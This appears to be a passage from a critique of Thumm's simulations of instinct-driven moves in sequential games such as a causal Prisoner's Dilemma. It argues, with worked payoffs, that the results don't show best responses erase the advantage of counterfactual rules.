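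Leaders chose to act on instinct in 96 per cent of cases, but they made the same moves they would have made by deliberating. Thumm explains that good instincts agree with the best move and rational leaders ignore poor ones, so the outcome is the same. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 96 per cent figure unless few leaders had poor instincts, yet he varied the quality of their instincts from poor to good.

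He also argues that followers respond to the move they see, whatever kind of action produced it. He concludes that best responses eliminate any advantage from the causal kinds of action, and that models of strategic AI agents need solution concepts that don't assume best responses.

The simulations don't support such a general conclusion, because the instincts in them may have contained no useful information. Thumm describes one of the games, a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in an appendix. A hidden factor determines whether the leader's instinct is to cooperate, which happens 70 per cent of the time in one scenario and 30 per cent in the other. The payoffs are those of a standard Prisoner's Dilemma and, as described, don't depend on the hidden factor. An instinct that carries no information about the payoffs or the rival can't improve a player's choice, so causal game theory also predicts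 no gain here. In the other games too, Thumm describes no hidden factor that affects both instincts and payoffs.

Some of the hand-crafted games tested whether instincts help players coordinate, but a follower who sees the leader's move can already coordinate with it. In one of Thumm's examples, each player chooses one of three moves. If their choices match, both get 15, 10 or 5, depending on the move, and otherwise they get nothing. The leader chooses the move worth 15 and the follower copies it, so an instinct can't improve the result.

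The result is different if a hidden factor affects both instincts and payoffs. Suppose player 1 moves first in scenario M2 of the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, and player 2 sees the move before responding. If both can make only fixed moves, both defect and get −1.92. If both can use counterfactual rules, player 1 does the opposite of instinct, player 2's best response is to do the same, and both get 0. The advantage of counterfactual rules therefore remains even with exact best responses.

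A follower may also need to know what kind of action produced the leader's move. Suppose player 2 can't consult an instinct and sees player 1 cooperate.

| How player 1 came to cooperate | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed move** | −1.02 | −0.48 |
| **Opposite of instinct** | −0.60 | −1.20 |

If player 1 always cooperates, player 2 learns nothing about player 1's circumstances from the move and should defect. If player 1 cooperated by going against an instinct to defect, player 1's circumstances must be good, and player 2 should cooperate.
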